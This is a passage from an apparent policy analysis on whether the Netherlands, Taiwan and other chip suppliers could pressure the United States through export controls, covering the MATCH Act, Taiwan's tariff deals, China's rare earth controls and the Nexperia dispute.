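In July senior senators planned to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had not publicly taken a position, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website. The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

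Until November, the MATCH Act looked unlikely to become law, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). That month, news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Other reports described how Nvidia chips were smuggled to China through Singapore. Reiners writes that Huang had persuaded Trump to enforce chip controls loosely, and that the scandal reduced Huang's influence and strengthened supporters of tougher rules.

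Although the scandal involved American chips rather than Dutch machines, it helped the bill more than anything ASML had done. The Dutch had lobbied for months, and Reiners reports that even the royal family took part, but this could not outweigh a change in the balance of power in Washington.

Nvidia had been more successful in 2025, when it lobbied, with White House support, to have Congress remove a similar restriction on chip sales from the defence bill. Allies might therefore have more influence on American policy if they worked through the American companies that need their machines and chips. But Nvidia would be a difficult partner in this case, because it had reasons to improve its reputation on China and did not need ASML to service Chinese plants.

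On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed putting all three bills into the defence package. Politico called the endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not voted on the final text by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The MATCH Act is therefore likely to become law unless negotiators remove it before the vote.

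### How much discretion the White House would keep

Trump's officials might not enforce the act strictly. Reiners points out that Trump has tried to protect Nvidia and stay on good terms with China's president, Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk also expects the administration to do little more than the minimum.

The text would have officials judge whether an ally's controls had the same practical effect as American ones. The April and June versions would also let them extend the deadline once. Under the terms reported in December, they would decide whether ASML could service restricted machines.

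This discretion could spare ASML some losses, but it might also weaken the Dutch government's position. A complete ban would leave Washington little to threaten in that market, but if ASML depended on American licences, officials could delay or refuse them whenever they wanted something from the Dutch. Suppose the Netherlands threatened to stop EUV deliveries because an American president was using AI to seize power. The Commerce Department could then refuse ASML's servicing licences without needing approval from Congress.

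Washington could already do much of this through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Biden's officials hesitated to use it against allies, but the MATCH Act would have directed their successors to do so. ChinaTalk adds that a law gives a president political cover in negotiations with China, because he can say that Congress left him no choice. A president could also make that argument to the Dutch.

### The Dutch and European response

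The Dutch government objected mainly that the US bill to curb ASML's sales would apply outside the United States. In November its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The minister also said the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

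The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) described these preparations as the run-up to a confrontation. But in the remarks Quell reported, Sjoerdsma named no countermeasure. A vague warning leaves the government room to back down, which makes it a weaker deterrent. American lawmakers could not weigh the harm from Dutch retaliation against the bill's benefits because they did not know what the retaliation would be.

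Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the MATCH Act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*), but Congress may have voted on the bill by then.

The Netherlands had more European support than in 2023. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed it at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers also raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in playing up disputes between Western allies, but it was relaying a Politico report. Germany had an industrial reason to help, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

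The European protest did not stop the bill, which Scott endorsed three days later. Baumgartner's amendment had already replaced the servicing ban with a licence requirement in June, so that change is not evidence that the protest worked. Dutch ministers had been lobbying since the spring, which may have contributed to the change. American lawmakers may also have wanted to make the bill easier to pass.

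#### Could the EU treat the bill as coercion?

The MATCH Act fits the EU's definition of coercion well because it would restrict European trade unless the Netherlands adopts particular controls. Such a threat is enough for the Commission to start an examination, even before the American controls take effect.

Getting enough votes would be harder. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it have about 45 percent of the EU's population, which is enough to block a decision but well short of the 65 percent needed to approve one. They would also have to win over at least nine more countries. The EU could take about six months to establish that the bill was coercive, longer than the 150 days the Dutch would have to comply.

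European governments have forced Washington to withdraw a similar measure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. According to ChinaTalk, European governments told companies to continue, and the administration lifted the sanctions a few months later.

ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would provoke the same resistance. European leaders saw the pipeline as important to their countries' energy security, while the new controls threaten the sales of particular companies. It also notes that European governments had not broken with Washington over Greenland or the cut-off of Anthropic's models, both of which it considers far more serious.

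The Dutch government could order ASML to keep servicing its Chinese customers, as European governments did with the pipeline companies, but ASML would then risk losing access to its own light sources. If it obeyed Washington instead, it might break Chinese law. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees this year with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. In the similar conflict over Iran, European energy companies obeyed the United States.

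### Why export licences remain national

EU treaties give the Union control over trade policy but leave national security to the member states, and export controls concern both. The EU therefore has a common list of sensitive goods and rules for exporting them, while national authorities decide on each export licence application. Governments want to keep this power because licensing decisions often rely on secret intelligence and a refusal can cost their own industries a lot of money.

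Bruegel argues that this arrangement leaves some of Europe's power unused. Washington needs Dutch consent, and closer EU coordination would help Europe set terms for it and make the Netherlands less exposed. The MATCH Act partly supports this view, since Congress would not need to pressure allies if American controls worked without them.

Casteels accepts that Washington depends on Dutch cooperation, but argues that Bruegel confuses the Netherlands with Europe. The Dutch government issues the licences, and the United States prefers to negotiate with one capital at a time. Casteels also thinks the Netherlands would find it much harder to replace American customers and components than the United States would to do without Dutch consent. He points out that the Dutch responded to American pressure in June by sending a trade delegation.

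The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because if Washington gains by dealing with national governments separately, Europe has good reason to coordinate. A joint position could let the EU respond where it is strongest, for example by limiting American companies' access to its market. The Netherlands has too small a market to make that threat alone.

But coordination would not give ASML another supplier of light sources for its machines or replace American military protection, so Casteels is right that the Dutch would remain vulnerable. Coordination would also give other governments influence over how to use ASML. In 2023 the largest member states hoped to use the company to protect their car industries, and they might again trade Dutch interests for lower American tariffs.

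As a first step short of a common licensing authority, member states could agree to consult one another before adopting new export controls under a deadline set by a foreign government. The Netherlands would keep its licensing powers, but Washington would find it harder to reach a quick deal with the Dutch government alone.

### Pax Silica and Dutch membership

While the Netherlands fought the MATCH Act, it joined an American coalition to secure the chip supply chain. The US State Department launched the coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to coordinate policy on minerals, chipmaking, data centres and the energy they need. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. The Dutch took part in the first meeting but did not sign the declaration then. They joined in June 2026, the same month that Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's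 models and Lutnick confronted ASML.

The declaration gives the Netherlands regular contact with American officials and a chance to influence plans before they become demands. The Dutch government apparently thought this worth having even during a dispute over ASML. The declaration is not legally binding, so it does not oblige the Netherlands to adopt American export controls or to keep supplying American plants. Membership also did not protect the Dutch from the MATCH Act.

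The decision suggests that the Dutch were trying to become more useful to Washington, not preparing to cut it off. That may be a sensible way to gain influence over ordinary chip policy, but it would make the threat of a sudden embargo less credible. Dutch companies would plan their investments around cooperation with the United States and have more to lose if it ended.

Pax Silica also brings the Netherlands together with Japan and South Korea, which would be valuable partners in any attempt to restrain the United States. Officials from the three countries could use its meetings to learn how much each country depends on the others and what each would be willing to risk. But they would have to make any plan to withhold supplies from the United States elsewhere, because it leads the coalition.

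## Taiwan and TSMC

American AI developers would notice a halt in Taiwanese chip shipments within weeks, far sooner than a halt in deliveries of Dutch machines. But Taiwan has more to lose than any other supplier from a break with Washington. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and only the United States sells Taiwan large quantities of weapons. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration used tariffs to press TSMC to move production to the United States. Taiwan bargained over the terms and refused some of them, but it does not appear to have threatened to withhold chips.

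### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese see their chip industry as military protection, which the journalist Craig Addison called a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. China buys Taiwanese chips, so an invasion that stopped the factories would damage its own economy. Other countries that buy the chips have a reason to help defend the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, partly because chip production would stop.

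American policy gives this argument some support. The White House's National Security Strategy of December 2025 named chip production as one reason for American interest in Taiwan. When the United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal two months later, the Associated Press (2026) described the United States as still reliant on the island for chips. But the strategy put more weight on Taiwan's location between Northeast and Southeast Asia. The United States also protected Taiwan long before it needed the chips. It sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area during a crisis in 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and American companies still made most of their best chips themselves.

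Taiwan's chip industry probably deters a Chinese attack less than it used to. American export rules ended TSMC's business with Huawei in 2020, and in late 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for most Chinese customers. China has less to lose from a war if it cannot buy the best chips anyway, and it might see a halt in chip supplies to the United States as a gain.

An American government that cared mainly about chips could also move the factories off the island instead of defending it. Trump has complained that Taiwan "took" America's chip industry, but an American scholar rejects that claim in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026). In September 2025 Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued that Taiwan would be safer with a smaller share of production. He said the United States could hardly defend the island if it had to get the chips it needed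 from there.

### Tariffs and investment pledges

Trump announced a 32 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods in April 2025 and lowered it to 20 percent in August. Chips were exempt, but that same month he threatened a separate tariff of about 100 percent on them, which companies could avoid by building plants in the United States.

TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, which would pay for 12 chipmaking and packaging facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists an original commitment of $65 billion, another $100 billion in March 2025 and $100 billion more in July 2026.

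In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment and tariffs. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent.

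The memorandum also set import quotas in case the United States imposed broader tariffs on chips. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

Once a company has finished new American plants, it may import three chips without paying the tariff for every two those plants make. To supply its American customers entirely duty-free, it would have to make at least 40 percent of their chips in the United States. Making that share domestically would also weaken a Taiwanese embargo. If American plants could handle every stage of production for 40 percent of the accelerators American companies normally add, those companies would have about 63 percent of their normal compute after a year without imports. With a domestic share of 10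 percent, they would have 45 percent.

A broader trade agreement followed on 12 February. Eight days later the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement had reduced. Taiwan was still waiting in March for Washington to confirm the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), and the legislature had not yet reviewed it. A later notice in the Federal Register explained how the United States would implement some of the tariff terms. The ruling did not affect the chip tariffs, which rest on a separate law on threats to national security.

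### What Taiwan refused and what it obtained

Lutnick first proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. He later said that the January deal called for Taiwan to move 40 percent of its chip production to the United States. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief negotiator, rejected both ideas. Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) reports that Cheng called the 40 percent goal "impossible" and said she had told the Americans so "very clearly".

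| American request | Taiwan's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| An even split of production for American needs | Refused in October 2025 | Lutnick said in September 2026 that the American share of world production could reach 50 percent by the end of Trump's term |
| A move of 40 percent of Taiwan's chip production | Refused in February 2026 | Lutnick still said in September that the deal required it |
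| More investment in American plants | Accepted in January 2026 | TSMC raised its pledges to $265 billion in July |
| Export controls that match American ones | Accepted in February 2026 | The legislature still had to review the agreement |

Lutnick's figures may be unreliable. He said the United States made less than 2 percent of the world's chips when Trump took office, but his own department's fact sheet gives "less than 10 percent" for 2024. The dispute over 40 percent matters less than it seems, because the quotas could push TSMC towards a similar result even though they would apply only to a company's American sales and not to all of Taiwan's production. TSMC gets about three quarters of its revenue from customers based in North America, so 40 percent of their chips would be about 30 percent of its business.

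Taiwan obtained the lower general tariff and a promise of favourable treatment on chips, but not protection from new tariffs. The February deal, *Agreement Between the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office*, lets either side impose additional tariffs for economic or national security, or end the agreement with six months' notice. In July the US trade representative announced a new 10 percent tariff on some Taiwanese goods. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reports that the rate could still change after an investigation into excess industrial capacity.

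Taiwan has also tried to delay the wider chip tariffs. Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, reported in *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) that Cheng asked Washington in June to settle the quotas and exemptions first. Cheng said that until then, the later the tariffs came, the better.

### Taiwan's export and technology rules

Taiwan's government can limit the technology that TSMC takes abroad and the chips it ships. Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which the legislature tightened in 2025, requires companies to get approval for large or sensitive investments abroad. Officials can reject an investment or attach conditions if it would harm national security or economic development.

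Officials use this power to keep TSMC's newest processes at home. In April 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai described the policy as "N-1", meaning that plants abroad must be at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. By November officials were calling it "N-2", or two generations behind. Neither rule is in the statute, so a cabinet could relax them without changing the law. After TSMC's July pledge, the cabinet made a looser promise to work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

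What the N-2 rule allows abroad depends on how officials count generations. If the 2-nanometre process is TSMC's newest, the rule allows the 5-nanometre generation abroad but not the 3-nanometre one. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2027, which would comply only if Taiwan had started a newer process by then and officials counted it as a new generation.

The rule does more to protect Taiwan's technical lead than its control over the supply of AI chips. Nvidia's accelerators usually use an older process than the newest phone chips. Its Blackwell accelerators, for example, use a version of the 5-nanometre process, which the rule already allows TSMC to run abroad. The rule also does not limit how many chips TSMC makes in other countries. The government could try to limit this by refusing to approve new plants, but it has promised to help Taiwanese companies invest in the United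 States. *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the cabinet respected TSMC's decision to expand there.

Taiwan controls exports through a list of sensitive goods and a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive them. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the second list. The Foreign Trade Act also lets the government restrict trade with a whole country to protect national security, but it must then ask the legislature to ratify the decision. Opposition parties hold a majority there, so a president who wanted to cut off the United States under this power would need some of their votes.

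The February agreement would tie these controls more closely to American policy by aligning Taiwan's rules with those of the United States, particularly the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The agreement's security chapter does not oblige Taiwan to keep selling chips to American companies. But it says Washington will consider Taiwan's cooperation on security when deciding on tariff exemptions, so even a small restriction on sales could expose Taiwan to higher tariffs.

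### The restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan has used chip exports for an openly political purpose at least once. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, wanted Taiwan to move its representative office (in effect an embassy) out of the capital, Pretoria. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that in 60 days exporters would start needing approval to ship 47 products, including many kinds of chips, to South Africa.

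Taiwan suspended the plan two days later, after South Africa responded to the announcement by asking for talks. South Africa had not promised to let the office stay in Pretoria. It had also pointed out that it supplies platinum-group metals, such as palladium, that chipmakers need.

The case shows that Taiwan's government will consider using chips as leverage when a dispute concerns its international status. But South Africa is a small customer, and Taiwan gave it two months' notice and left itself an easy way to back down. The United States is TSMC's largest market and could retaliate much more severely than South Africa could, so the threat to South Africa is weak evidence that Taiwan would threaten Washington.

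### What a cut-off would cost Taiwan

TSMC had about $122 billion in sales in 2025. At that level, losing all its North American customers would cost it about $90 billion a year, equal to roughly a tenth of Taiwan's economic output. Halting only accelerator sales would cost less, but the customers affected would include Nvidia, one of TSMC's largest. TSMC's managers would also have to answer to foreign investors, who own more than 70 percent of the company. Taiwan's government owns only about 6 percent, so it would have to rely on its legal powers to enforce an embargo.

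The United States could then use TSMC's dependence on American technology against it. Washington could bar American toolmakers from supplying parts or sending engineers to TSMC's plants in Taiwan. That would normally hurt American AI companies too, because they rely on the same plants, but Washington would have less reason to hold back once Taiwan had stopped selling to them. It could also threaten TSMC's property in Arizona, which grows more valuable with each new investment pledge.

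Taiwan's greatest risk is military, because Washington could respond to an embargo by delaying weapons, or just by casting doubt on whether it would help in a war. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to providing defensive weapons, but not to fighting for the island. Taiwan is still waiting for many weapons it has ordered. In the February agreement, it resolved to spend more than 3 percent of its economic output on defence each year. President Lai Ching-te has also proposed a special defence budget of nearly $40 billion over eight years, which the senior American envoy in Taipei supports, according to FAPA's *Calls to Elevate AIT "Director" to U.S. "Representative"* (2026).

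China might see such a quarrel as a good moment to act. It could board ships bound for Taiwan or declare a blockade rather than invade, then wait to see whether the United States responded. In late August 2026, the Taipei Times reported that China had deployed a record number of ships near the island.

Suppose Taiwan thought a war would be ten times as bad for it as the American misuse of AI it wanted to stop. Taiwan should then reject an embargo that had a 20 percent chance of success but raised the chance of war by more than 2 percentage points, even before counting lost sales. Few Taiwanese leaders could be confident that the increase would be that small.

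Partners could share some of this risk, but Taiwan is poorly placed to organise them. Only about a dozen states recognise it, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it only as a guest of the American-led chip coalition. A joint plan to withhold supplies would probably have to start in the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, with Taiwan joining quietly or not at all.

Taiwan's threat to stop chip shipments would be more believable if Washington had already abandoned the island, for example in a bargain with China, because Taiwan would then have much less American protection to lose. The threat might also deter such a bargain. But it would mainly protect Taiwan itself, since its government would have little reason to take the same risk over domestic surveillance in the United States or a reckless AI project.

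### Influence without a threat

Taiwan might not need to threaten anyone, because American officials may avoid disrupting supplies if they know how much they depend on its factories. The chip tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 is good evidence of this. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that it puts a 25 percent charge on certain advanced chips but exempts those for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports is now on the table* that the exemption let $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff. At 25 percent, the charge would have been about $36 billion.

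Washington made this exemption because American companies needed the imports, not because Taiwan had threatened an embargo. The companies still defend it. In June the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and cause companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but Trump's officials evidently took the problem seriously when they wrote the tariff.

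The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by 1 July but had not published its findings by late August. In September Lutnick said the administration was preparing new chip tariffs, with relief for companies that manufacture in the United States.

This kind of influence works when an American policy would itself interrupt the supply of chips, as a high tariff or a failure to deter a Chinese attack would. Using AI to track political opponents would not interrupt the supply, so dependence on Taiwanese chips would give a president a reason to hold back only if he expected Taiwan to respond to the surveillance. For the reasons above, he probably would not expect that.

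Dependence on TSMC also gives the United States a reason to replace it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends making advanced AI chips in the United States so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks American plants are unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Even if he is right, the United States would escape most of the pressure from an embargo if it matched only the capacity used for AI accelerators.

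Taiwan can slow that process at much less risk than withholding chips. It has already refused to move 40 percent of its production and still kept the January deal. It could also hold TSMC to a strict interpretation of the N-2 rule or take longer to approve new foreign plants. Washington might respond with higher tariffs, but American companies would pay part of them as long as they had to buy accelerators from Taiwan.

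## China's rare earth controls and the Nexperia dispute of 2025

No American ally has withheld chips or chipmaking machines from the United States, but China restricted essential supplies twice in 2025 and won concessions both times. It first limited exports of rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets and coatings. In the autumn it blocked exports of simple chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, until the Dutch government backed down. China had several advantages in these disputes that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would lack against the United States.

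### The April controls

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and yttrium. The controls also covered alloys and magnets made with them, according to the IEA's *Export controls on certain medium and heavy rare earth items* (2025).

China had first matched the American tariffs exactly, but equal tariffs hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys. Cory Combs told a US congressional commission that China added the rare earth controls to offset this disadvantage (*Cory Combs Testimony*, 2025). The controls cost China little because rare earths are a small share of its exports (Fortune, 2025). Buyers had few alternatives because China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths (Taylor Wessing, 2026) and makes 94 percent of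 the most common type of strong magnet (Center on Global Energy Policy).

The controls applied to exports to every country. By June China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. Slow licensing suited China better than an open embargo because China could deny that it was breaking any agreement and could reward a concession by approving more applications.

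Carmakers use rare earths in power steering, sensors and seat belts, and they ran short within weeks. Chinese magnet shipments to Germany halved between March and April. In May, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car, and several European parts suppliers shut production lines.

### What the United States gave up

On 11 May American and Chinese negotiators agreed to a 90-day tariff truce. Trump soon accused China of breaking it by holding back rare earth licences. On 28 May his administration said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students and told American companies to stop selling chip-design software to China. The two sides reached a new agreement in London on 11 June, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in July.

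China had shown that it could bring the United States back to negotiations, but its gains were limited. The Spokesman-Review reports that the White House had restricted the software in response to the rare earth limits, so lifting the restrictions only undid American retaliation. The London agreement also left American tariffs on Chinese goods at 55 percent, by the administration's count, and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 10 percent.

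On 9 October China went much further, announcing controls on five more rare earths and requiring a Chinese licence for some products made abroad with Chinese materials or technology (China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*). The licence requirement resembled the American Foreign Direct Product Rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff but dropped the threat after he and Xi Jinping reached a deal in South Korea on 30 October.

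As part of the deal, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its "affiliates rule". That rule, which the United States had introduced ten days before the October controls, extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on US restricted lists. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the two suspensions as an exchange, according to Mondaq. Both governments later extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026; Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The matching dates are further evidence that the two measures were linked.

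The rest of the deal is harder to attribute to rare earths. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists many other Chinese promises, including large soybean purchases and an end to investigations of American chip companies. The table gives the most likely main reason for each American step.

| American step | Date | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
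| Lifted restrictions on chip-design software | July 2025 | Rare earth licences, though the restrictions were a response to slow licensing |
| Suspended the affiliates rule | November 2025 | Suspension of China's October controls |
| Cut tariffs related to the drug fentanyl by 10 percentage points | November 2025 | China's promise to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl |
| Suspended measures against Chinese shipping | November 2025 | China's removal of its own measures against American shipping |

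The steps that China persuaded Washington to reverse were mostly recent. The White House's list of concessions does not include the older controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, which matter more to both countries. Allies trying to restrain the United States would probably also find it easier to get Washington to reverse a new measure than a policy it considered vital.

### How the controls affected later supply

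The White House said China would issue general licences that would in practice remove its controls on rare earths and several other minerals. Exports to the United States did not fully recover. According to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. Aircraft-engine makers, which use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings, had to ration it. In November 2025, Chinese magnet exports to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 percent lower.

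The shortages also gave the United States a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. By the spring of 2026 the government had committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earth projects. But new mines and refineries take years to build. In 2025 American production met about a third of the country's demand for rare earth compounds and metals, and China supplied 71 percent of the imports.

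An allied embargo on chips would probably provoke a similar effort. The allies might win concessions from a first embargo and find a second one less effective.

### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Nexperia makes basic chips, such as transistors, that carmakers need in large numbers. It is based in the Netherlands, but a Chinese company, Wingtech, owns it. In the summer of 2025 Nexperia began moving production know-how to China and placing unusually large orders with a struggling Chinese chipmaker, according to Bruegel.

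On 30 September the Dutch government ordered Nexperia not to move assets or make other major changes without permission. A Dutch court then removed Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. Within days, China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged there.

Nexperia made many of its wafers in Hamburg but sent them to Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut them into chips and packaged them. Packaging gives a chip its protective casing and the contacts that connect it to a circuit board. A carmaker can't use an uncut wafer, so the Hamburg plant could not supply European customers without a packaging plant.

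The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global that Dongguan had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). If that is right, and other plants could not package more than usual, Nexperia could have supplied at most about 30 percent of its normal output during the block, even if it had made more wafers in Hamburg.

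European carmakers feared that a shortage of very cheap parts would force them to stop production. In mid-November, Nexperia's customers were still discussing how to work around the block. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, a decision that Bruegel attributes to panic in the European car industry. The Netherlands makes few cars, so much of the pressure came from industries in other countries. Allies that withheld chips from the United States could face similar pressure from partners whose hospitals and companies use American AI.

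Exports resumed partly because of the Dutch suspension, but China had already promised the United States that it would let trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants restart. It made that promise in the deal that suspended the affiliates rule. That rule also affected Nexperia, because Wingtech was on a US restricted list. The United States and China therefore settled part of the dispute without the Dutch government.

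China did not get everything it wanted. The Dutch government suspended its order, but the court's measures remained in force. Court-appointed officials still ran Nexperia in November 2026 and were asking investors whether they wanted to buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). In July, China's commerce ministry said that both governments wanted the companies to resolve the dispute through talks (Wang, 2026: *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*).

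The dispute also split the supply chain. Nexperia's Chinese business started looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain and resumed work in Dongguan, Yicai Global reports. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, which it accuses of setting up a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

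### Why several threats are stronger than one

China used rare earth controls alongside tariffs on farm goods, blacklists and investigations of American companies. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why a state gains power by combining threats. It uses the term "hegemon" for a state that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships.

Their model begins with a company that receives goods before it pays for them. Suppose it buys inputs A and B from different suppliers. If it fails to pay for A, it loses access to A but can still buy B. The cost of cheating is

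β[*v*(A, B) − *v*(B)].

Here *v* is the value of the company's future business with the inputs in brackets, and β is a number below 1 that gives future business less weight than present business. If a hegemon makes both suppliers punish the company together, cheating either one costs it access to both:

β*v*(A, B).

Suppose future business is worth 100 with both inputs, 80 with either one and nothing with neither. If β is 0.9, losing one input costs the company 18 and losing both costs it 90. The joint threat is five times as strong because the company can no longer make up for the loss of one input with the other.

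In the basic model, the company also benefits from the joint threat, because suppliers can trust it with larger orders when it has more to lose by cheating. The hegemon can then demand something in return, such as money, a political concession or an end to trade with a rival, as long as the company is no worse off overall. An extension of the model lets the hegemon cut off companies that refuse, which is closer to an embargo. Clayton and colleagues prove that in the basic model a hegemon never does worse by combining all the threats available to it.

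This helps explain why the Dutch would struggle if a dispute spread beyond chips. They could withhold only ASML's machines and services, while the United States could combine several economic threats with a military one, which the model does not cover.

Combining threats helps less when each input is indispensable on its own. If the company in the example could do nothing with only A or only B, it would lose the full 90 without either one, and no more than that without both. Processors and high-bandwidth memory are similar to A and B in this case. If Taiwan stopped all accelerator shipments, stopping South Korean memory shipments too would add little at first.

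But no ally could cut off all chip supplies to the United States, because American plants can make some processors and Micron can supply some memory. The Netherlands could help Taiwan and South Korea by withholding the machines and servicing that American companies would need to expand production. A joint embargo would therefore be most useful if it lasted long enough for the United States to start replacing its suppliers.

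#### When a small alternative is enough

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a state's power over a target drops sharply once the target has even a small alternative, so a state that controls 95 percent of an input has much more power than one that controls 85 percent. In its example, if China provided 10 percent of the world's basic financial services, a medium-sized country could turn to Chinese providers and withstand much of the pressure from the United States.

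The argument is weaker for an embargo on American AI companies. They buy so many chips that a supplier with 10 percent of world production couldn't meet their needs, though it could easily meet a smaller country's. Allies could therefore lose some market share and still seriously damage these companies, though American chip production would reduce the damage.

Clayton and colleagues also argue that a hegemon can benefit from limiting its threats, because if it threatens other countries too often, they will look for alternatives and its power will shrink. This gives the United States a reason not to use AI to coerce its allies, even if they never threaten an embargo, but it gives a president much less reason not to misuse AI at home.

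### Which advantages the allies share

China could act quickly, control what its exporters sold and absorb the losses, and it did not depend on the United States for protection. These advantages overlap with the three conditions for leverage that Dylan drew from the Dutch negotiations. The table compares China's position on rare earths with the position each ally would have in an embargo on the United States. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

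| | How soon supplies would run short | Government control over exports | Likely losses | Dependence on American protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Weeks | Strong, through licences | Small for rare earths, larger after retaliation | None |
| Netherlands | A year or more for machines, less for servicing | Strong on paper, but it lost track of ASML's sales in 2023 | Moderate at first, severe after retaliation | High |
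| Japan | Probably months for wafers and photoresist | Strong, through licences | Fairly small for materials, larger after retaliation | High |
| South Korea | Weeks to a few months | Legal powers over private companies | Large, because chips are its biggest export | High |
| Taiwan | Weeks | Some powers need the legislature's approval | Very large | Very high |

Taiwan and South Korea could act about as quickly as China, but they would lose far more income. Chinese exporters also have little power to oppose their government, whereas companies and voters in the four democracies could demand that their governments end an embargo.

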